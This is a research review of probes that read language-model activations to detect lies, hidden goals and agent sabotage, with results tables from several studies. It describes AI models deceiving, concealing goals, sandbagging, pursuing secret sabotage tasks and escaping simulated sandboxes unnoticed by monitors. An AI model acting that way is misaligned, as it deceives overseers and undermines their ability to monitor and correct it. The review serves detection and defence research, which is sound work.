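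Missed attacks generate no complaints and barely change how often a system flags exchanges. Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, and a system flags 50 in every 100,000, nearly all of them false alarms. If a change in traffic made it miss every harmful exchange, its flag rate would fall only from 50 to 49. To detect the change, a developer could insert known harmful requests into new kinds of traffic, such as longer prompts, and count how many the probe catches. Alternatively, the developer could run the second-stage classifier on a random sample of the exchanges that the probe didn't flag. This would test the probe on real attacks, but at this rate a sample of a million exchanges would contain only about ten.

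## Deception probes: one detector or many

A request for help with a cyberattack has to describe the attack somewhere in the text, but a deceptive answer can look exactly like an honest one. For example, two models can deny having a hidden goal in the same words when only one of them is telling the truth. A probe might tell the two answers apart because it takes the model's activations as input.

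Developers now often monitor one model with another, which reads the first model's actions and the reasoning it writes before acting. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that this is becoming less reliable, as several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

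凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives some of the figures. Without writing any reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs.

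### Training on two instructions

The usual way to train a deception probe uses instructions to pretend, rather than real deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe it in detail in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The researchers tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world, and they insert the same reply under both instructions, such as a sentence that begins "The blue whale is the". A logistic regression then learns to predict from the activations which instruction the model received. The researchers leave out the last five tokens so that the probe cannot learn whether the statement turns out to be true.

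Real deception differs from these training examples in several ways. The model has a reason to deceive, may do so without being told to, and writes the reply itself. The content of the reply is also deceptive, whereas the training examples use the same text in both classes.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on five probes trained on instruction pairs. Four of them had an AUROC above 0.95 on a test where, again, only the system prompt distinguished honest from deceptive examples, but the best probe reached only 0.706 on role-playing scenarios, where the answers themselves differed. A similar probe on Llama 3.3 70B had reached 0.964 on the role-playing scenarios, so model size may matter too.

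### Sixteen kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues tested whether other instructions would produce a better probe. They wrote 16 pairs of instructions that each targeted one kind of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or white lies, and 34 pairs that expressed the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty in different ways. They trained the probes on Gemma 2 9B and tested them on ten datasets of the model's own answers.

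| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Default instructions | 0.689 | – |
| Best single probe for all datasets | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best deception type for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

They also trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens to find out which choices matter most. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the choice of instructions explained 71.0%.

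Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than any particular content, and that collecting more varied facts is not worth much effort. But a factor's share of the variance depends on how widely the researchers varied it. All the training replies were short factual statements, so the 2.5% share is weak evidence about what realistic conversations would add.

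The largest gain came on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. The default probe had an AUROC of 0.374 there, so it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The best targeted probe, trained on instructions about lying under pressure, reached 0.697. Reversing the default probe's scores would have raised its AUROC to 0.626, which is most of the improvement.

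One example suggests why the scores reversed. The model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about software faults in the 737 MAX. The default probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on instructions about overt lying did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may score true answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. In the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues studied, factuality scores likewise followed the model's role.

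### Choosing a probe after seeing the answers

The gain of 0.108 is an upper limit for these probes because the researchers used each dataset's labels to pick the targeted probe that scored best on it. The developer of a deployed monitor does not know what kind of deception will occur and has no labels for it. A developer with labels could train a new probe on them, and probes trained that way had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

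Picking the probe with the highest score also selects partly for luck. Suppose 16 probes all have a true AUROC of 0.70, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of the 16 measured values will average about 0.75.

A developer could instead run all the probes and flag an answer when any one of them does, but the false alarms would add up. If each of 16 probes independently flagged 1% of honest answers, together they would flag 15%. The real probes overlap, so combining them would add fewer false alarms but also catch less additional deception. The scores of six probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. Natarajan and colleagues found only four distinct groups among the 16.

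Two further tests examined whether a developer could choose a good probe in advance. In the first, the model produced examples of each kind of deception, following instructions worded differently from those in the training data. The matching probe was among the three best for 8 of the 16 kinds, compared with about three expected by chance, and it beat the default probe on 12. So knowing the kind of deception helps. But the model was again following explicit instructions to deceive, which makes this test much closer to the training data than unprompted deception would be. On several kinds, many of the other probes also scored highly, which suggests a shared signal.

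The second test took the probe that did best on one half of each dataset and checked its rank on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so luck does not explain most of the differences between probes. Both halves came from the same dataset, though, so this does not show that the chosen probe would also be the best on a new dataset.

### Liars' Bench and lies that score as honest

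Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench in November 2025 to test lie detectors on lies that differ in the model's reason for lying and in what it lies about. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested probes on four of the six Liars' Bench scenarios, using Mistral Small 3.1 24B. The table shows the AUROC of logistic regression probes at two layers, one a fifth and the other two thirds of the way through the network. The last column is for a probe trained on other examples of the same scenario.

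| Lie | Earlier layer | Later layer | Trained on same scenario, later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to be human, or another falsehood about itself, when told to | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Gives a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denies knowing how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

In the last row, the probe almost always scored the lies as more honest than the honest answers. A more flexible probe, which also used products of pairs of features, did no better, with an AUROC of 0.12 at the later layer. In the third row, the probe was weak at the earlier layer and usually wrong at the later one. The choice of layer can therefore affect the detection of a particular kind of lie far more than the average from Natarajan and colleagues suggests.

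The last column shows that the activations contain information that separates the classes, but this information may not be about lying. For example, if most of the honest answers in the last row admitted to the dangerous knowledge, a probe could score well just by detecting denials. These probes also had the advantage of reading the activations after a follow-up question that asked whether the last response was deceptive.

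### Whether the model believes what it says

Tests of lie detectors also need examples that really are lies. A model fine-tuned to deny knowing the user's gender may have learned the denial as a reflex, without representing it as false, in which case a probe that doesn't flag it would be correct.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of models meant to hide their beliefs and found limited evidence that most held those beliefs. The AISI researchers therefore trained 13 new models, based on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Each model's written reasoning includes its hidden belief, but its answer contradicts it. They also checked whether the beliefs affected other tasks. For instance, a model that believed the user was female should choose feminine forms when translating the user's words into French. One version used the expected gender in 78%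 of such cases.

Lie detectors worked better on more capable models when the models were prompted to lie. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 models ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. For four kinds of detector, the rank correlation between accuracy and the model's general capability was between 0.41 and 0.71.

But the probes did much worse on the 13 trained models. The table gives median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of a probe's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so random guessing would score 0.5.

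| Probe | Measure | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs | Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Instruction pairs | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" | Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| "Did you lie?" | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The second probe reads the model's activation while the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. Both probes still ranked the trained lies moderately well, but the instruction-pair probe's decisions were almost useless, so much of its failure came from its threshold. Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold to flag 1% of replies to everyday instructions, and that level did not suit the new conversations.

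Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues later found a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

The two probes also failed for different reasons. When an ordinary model was prompted to keep the user's gender secret, the instruction-pair probe was still close to chance, so it did not detect this kind of lie. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so its later failure probably came from the fine-tuning.

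### Discarding most of the activation

Discarding part of the activation can stop a probe from relying on accidental features of its training data. Suppose deception always raises the first entry of an activation. The second entry is higher for deceptive examples in the training data but lower for them in new data. A probe trained on both entries might have weights (1, 1), but the new data would need (1, −1), which is at right angles to (1, 1). Discarding the second entry leaves (1, 0), which is 45 degrees from both. The probe may lose some accuracy on the training data, but it will work much better on the new data.

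Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, used personas to choose which directions in activation space a probe should use. They had Llama 3.2 3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each character and found the main axes along which these averages differed. The first axis cleanly separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones. They then trained a probe on new examples, using only each example's position along the first three axes. They did the same for sycophancy with a separate set of characters.

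The method discards everything that does not distinguish the characters, including most of what is specific to one dataset. The probe's training examples do not influence which three numbers it receives, so a quirk in those examples can affect the probe only through those numbers.

Across ten datasets, five for deception and five for sycophancy, this improved most transfers from one dataset to another, especially those that had worked badly before. It sometimes lowered performance when the training and test data came from the same dataset, as in the example with two entries. A second experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave broadly similar results. But some test sets had only 22 to 40 examples, and three axes may miss forms of deception that do not resemble any of the characters.

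Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used the training data itself to look for a better subset of axes. They trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B's activations in role-playing scenarios and found the 100 axes along which those activations varied most. They described each axis by the examples at its two ends, and a language model rated how likely the axis was to represent deception in general. They kept the 19 axes with the highest rating. The table shows AUROC on two of the tests.

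| Axes available to the probe | Concealing insider trading | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| All of the activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen with labels from the test dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The descriptions closed 78% of the gap to the labelled search in one case and 25% in the other. A third test, on another insider-trading dataset, was uninformative because the ordinary probe already scored 0.874.

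Yoo and Skapars take the labelled search as evidence that a small transferable subspace exists. The search is weaker evidence than its scores suggest, because it could keep the axes on which the probe happened to point the right way. Even a probe with random weights would point the right way on about half of the axes. The 19 axes are more convincing, since nobody used the test data to choose them. By contrast, the axes that the original probe relied on most after ordinary training transferred no better than the whole activation.

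### A single probe trained on 163,016 transcripts

The strongest evidence for a general detector comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026). Its probes detected sabotage by AI agents and lies about hidden goals, although their training data contained very little of either.

They first narrowed the target to statements that the model believes are false, which leaves out misleading truths and deceptive intent. In nearly all the training examples, either the transcript shows that the statement is false or the fact is so well known that any competent model would know it, so the same labels work for every model.

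The data come from 28 families of examples, including lies under pressure, games of deception and assistants that misreport a tool's results. About three quarters of the transcripts end with a follow-up question about an earlier answer, such as "Did you answer accurately?"

| Earlier answer | Reply to the question | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | Honest |
| Honest | No | Falsehood |
| Deceptive | Yes | Falsehood |
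| Deceptive | No | Honest |

Neither the earlier answer nor the word "Yes" predicts the label, so a probe has to detect whether the two match.

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four designs, each of which reads six layers:

- The linear version trains one probe per layer on the last token and averages their scores.
- The second replaces each linear probe with a small neural network.
- The covariance probe combines the layers at every token of the final exchange, then uses both the average and the way the combined values vary together.
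- The axial probe is a small transformer that compares activations across tokens and layers. On the largest Qwen model it has about 7.3 million weights, compared with 25,000 for the linear version.

To score an agent's action, they ask "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and insert each possible reply in turn. The score is

score = probe("No.") − probe("Yes.")

The subtraction removes any offset that shifts both scores equally, though it would not correct a direction that had reversed.

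### Catching sabotage by agents

The researchers tested nine models from the Qwen3.5, Nemotron-3 and Kimi families, ranging from 2 billion to more than 500 billion parameters. In SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two sets of simulated computer tasks, an agent had an ordinary task and sometimes a secret second one. The probes had to distinguish steps taken after the agent began the secret task from earlier steps and from steps in honest runs.

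On Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 in SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only actions. In BashArena the scores were 0.980 and 0.976. The differences were much larger at a threshold with 1% false alarms, where the covariance probe caught about 73% of the later steps in both settings, 25 to 28 percentage points more than Kimi K3 caught as a monitor.

The next table shows the percentage of secret-task steps caught in SHADE-Arena at the same false-alarm rate.

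| Model | Linear | Small network | Axial | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 4.6 | 0.9 | 7.2 | 14.0 |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 18.7 | 23.2 | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 16.1 | 28.6 | 38.6 | 32.9 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6 | 39.2 | 29.9 | 29.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.4 | 30.5 | 61.2 | 64.5 |

The paper's claim that probes beat every action-only monitor is slightly too strong, because at this threshold GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1% of the steps by Kimi K3, slightly more than the best probe. A 1% false-alarm rate per step is also high for a task with many steps.

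The secret instruction was in the agent's system prompt, which the text monitors could not read but which affected the activations that the probes used. A probe could not succeed just by detecting the instruction, because steps before the agent acted on it counted as honest. But the instruction would still make a matching action easier to recognize, and an agent that had developed a bad goal in training would have no such instruction.

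### Lies that the transcript cannot reveal

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested falsehoods that nobody could identify from the text alone. In one test, Chinese models answered politically sensitive questions, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. All four kinds of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

In another test, eight fine-tuned models denied having hidden goals, lying about goals they had and answering honestly about goals they did not have. The axial probe had an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hid the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately did badly at mathematics. On that last model, the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, which suggests that without the example the model did not represent its denial as false.

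One of the eight models promoted a fictional cloud company to paying customers but behaved normally with free users. The probe recognized the model's denials of this goal to paying customers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997, but flagged only 2% of its denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when it talks to free users. If so, the probe is working correctly, but an auditor who speaks to the model only as a free user would learn nothing about the goal.

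### What could explain the different results

The studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Models in main test | Training data | AUROC on new kinds of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues | 9 billion parameters | About 200 facts under two instructions | 0.69 on average |
| Moustafa and colleagues | 24 billion | Benchmark examples and a sample of other lies | 0.13 to 0.84 |
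| Yoo and Skapars | 8 billion | One role-playing dataset | 0.61 to 0.87 |
| Cooney and colleagues | 27 billion | Questions about cities, then "Did you lie?" | 0.75 |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | 2 billion to over 500 billion | 163,016 transcripts in 28 families | Up to 0.987 on agents; 0.63 to 0.997 on hidden goals |

Probe type is unlikely to be the main reason. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests on agents, the four probe designs were within 0.05 of one another on the larger models, apart from Kimi K3. The linear probe caught the most on Nemotron-3 Ultra. Complex probes may be worth using on some models, but simple ones also did well with the new data.

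Model size explains part of the gap. Every probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family, and Cooney and colleagues saw a similar trend on prompted lies. But size cannot explain the results on hidden goals. Seven of the eight models in that test came from Cooney and colleagues and had 27 billion parameters, yet the median AUROC was 0.908, compared with 0.75 for the original "Did you lie?" probe. The two teams selected examples somewhat differently but tested the same kind of lie.

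That leaves the training data and the way the researchers question the model. On the three largest models, performance on SHADE-Arena kept improving as the training set grew from about 3,000 examples to 153,000. Each training set drew equally on all 28 families, so the improvement came from more data rather than more variety. Some kinds of variety may not help much. When Cooney and colleagues trained their instruction-pair probe on the more varied data of Natarajan and colleagues, its median accuracy on prompted lies fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

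The follow-up question probably accounts for much of the gain on hidden goals. The model's probabilities for the two replies to "Did you respond truthfully?" alone gave a median AUROC of 0.913, about the same as the axial probe. The question also makes the training and test inputs more alike. Whether the model has sabotaged a bank transfer or made a false statement about geography, the probe is then applied as the model answers a similar question about its own honesty. Closing phrases had improved the transfer of truth probes in the same way. On agents, though, the best probes detected more deception than the model's probabilities did, so the question doesn't fully explain their success.

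The concept being detected also differed. Natarajan and colleagues studied 16 kinds of deception, including evading a question and telling a partial truth, which a person can do without saying anything false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) makes the related point that developers often call a probe a deception detector when they have in effect trained it to detect lies. One detector may be enough for statements that a model believes are false, but misleading truths still need others.
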